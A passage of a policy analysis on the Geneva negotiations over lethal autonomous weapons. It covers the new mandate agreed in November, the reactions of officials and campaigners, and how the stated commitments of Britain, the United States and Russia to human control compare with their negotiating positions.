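The United States proposed five more years of talks, on voluntary guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Türkiye had declared in September that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and Reuters also names Israel as an opponent. The evidence on Britain is thinner, since its September statement neither supported nor rejected a treaty.

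Supporters of regulation were divided too. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. In the last hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of going home with nothing.

Negotiators announced a deal on Saturday 21 November. States will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons under humanitarian law, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument.

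Governments that want a treaty can take "elaborate" in the new mandate to mean drafting one, while those that don't can take it to mean further discussion. The new mandate is still a step forward, because it concerns the instrument itself, whereas the experts' previous task was to formulate *elements* of one. In September, Ireland, Mexico, Brazil and the ICRC had all opposed a simple renewal of the old mandate. They avoided a renewal and got a date three years earlier than the American proposal implied. But the work still proceeds by consensus, so in 2028 a single state will be able to block the instrument, or agree to it only if it is voluntary.

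### How officials and campaigners judged the result

The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the deal a "significant achievement". Thoeni said it showed that diplomacy can "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world, while Nakamitsu conceded that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

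Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that promotes international law, said states were putting the problem off for another two years. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said states had agreed that it was enough just to talk, "for the 14th year". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Before the conference, the ICRC had asked for such rules within a year.

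Both sides have a point. A shared goal and a date are worth having, given how little seemed possible on the Monday, when states couldn't even agree on the agenda, but two years is a long time given how fast armies are buying these weapons. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, accepted part of the blame on behalf of his profession, saying, "Diplomats are very slow."

Deen includes Iran in a list of conflicts where the growing use of autonomous weapons has prompted calls for a treaty. Campaigners also cite the 2026 strikes on Iran, especially the bombing of a school in Minab. Nobody has publicly established what part, if any, AI played in that bombing, so it is weak evidence for a rule about autonomous weapons. It is still a good reason to ask how armies check their targets.

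Some observers and former military officials think states should now consider negotiating outside the convention, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Willing states could then write stricter rules, and Russia could not stop them. Many governments, including some that want a treaty, dislike this idea. South Africa asked in September for a clear mandate to negotiate but warned that moving the talks to separate forums would deepen the divisions. India and South Korea also warned against fragmentation.

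The choice depends on what a treaty is for. If the main aim is to restrain the armies that have the most autonomous weapons, a treaty without Russia and the United States would achieve little at first. If the aim is to establish that such weapons are unacceptable, willing governments could begin without those two countries. Panama suggested the less drastic step of revisiting Article 8 of the convention, which covers amendments and new protocols.

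### Promises at home and positions in Geneva

A government that promises its public that humans will control weapons can show how serious it is by supporting the same rule internationally. This test is imperfect, since a serious government may still oppose a treaty because it distrusts the other signatories or fears that judges will read the text more strictly than intended. But a government that is certain it will always keep its promise usually gives up little by making it binding.

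Britain promised in 2013 that its weapons would always be under human control, but it now requires only "context-appropriate human involvement". At the September meeting its delegate asked for a way forward that could "command broad support", and in November, if the two EU diplomats are right, Britain resisted binding rules. Resisting them would fit the current policy, because a treaty might take away the ministry's freedom to judge the context. It would be harder to reconcile with the 2013 promise, because if Britain still meant "always" literally, it could easily have supported a binding rule that humans must control every use of a weapon.

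American diplomacy also matches the formal policy better than the stronger promises. In Geneva the United States defends the same room for "appropriate" judgement that the Pentagon's directive leaves. It has opposed even fairly modest steps, voting in 2025 against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that authorised a three-day meeting to exchange views and consider next steps. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before, but its delegates said the new one risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

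The directive differs from the account of the ATLAS project in which humans would always have the final decision on lethal action. If that were American policy for all weapons, a treaty requiring a human decision before each lethal shot would not change how American forces fight. Washington might still reject the treaty for other reasons, but it would have no need to reject the term "human control". The directive is therefore the better guide to which options the United States intends to keep open.

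Russia calls human control important and, in the same statement, insists that each state should choose its form. It voted against the 2023 resolution and then blocked formal negotiations in November. These positions are consistent, since a government can value control and still refuse to let others define it, but they leave outsiders with nothing to check. If a Russian spokesperson announced that a human controlled the gun at a crossroads, Russia could defend the statement whether an operator had aimed every shot or an officer had set the gun at dusk and gone to sleep.
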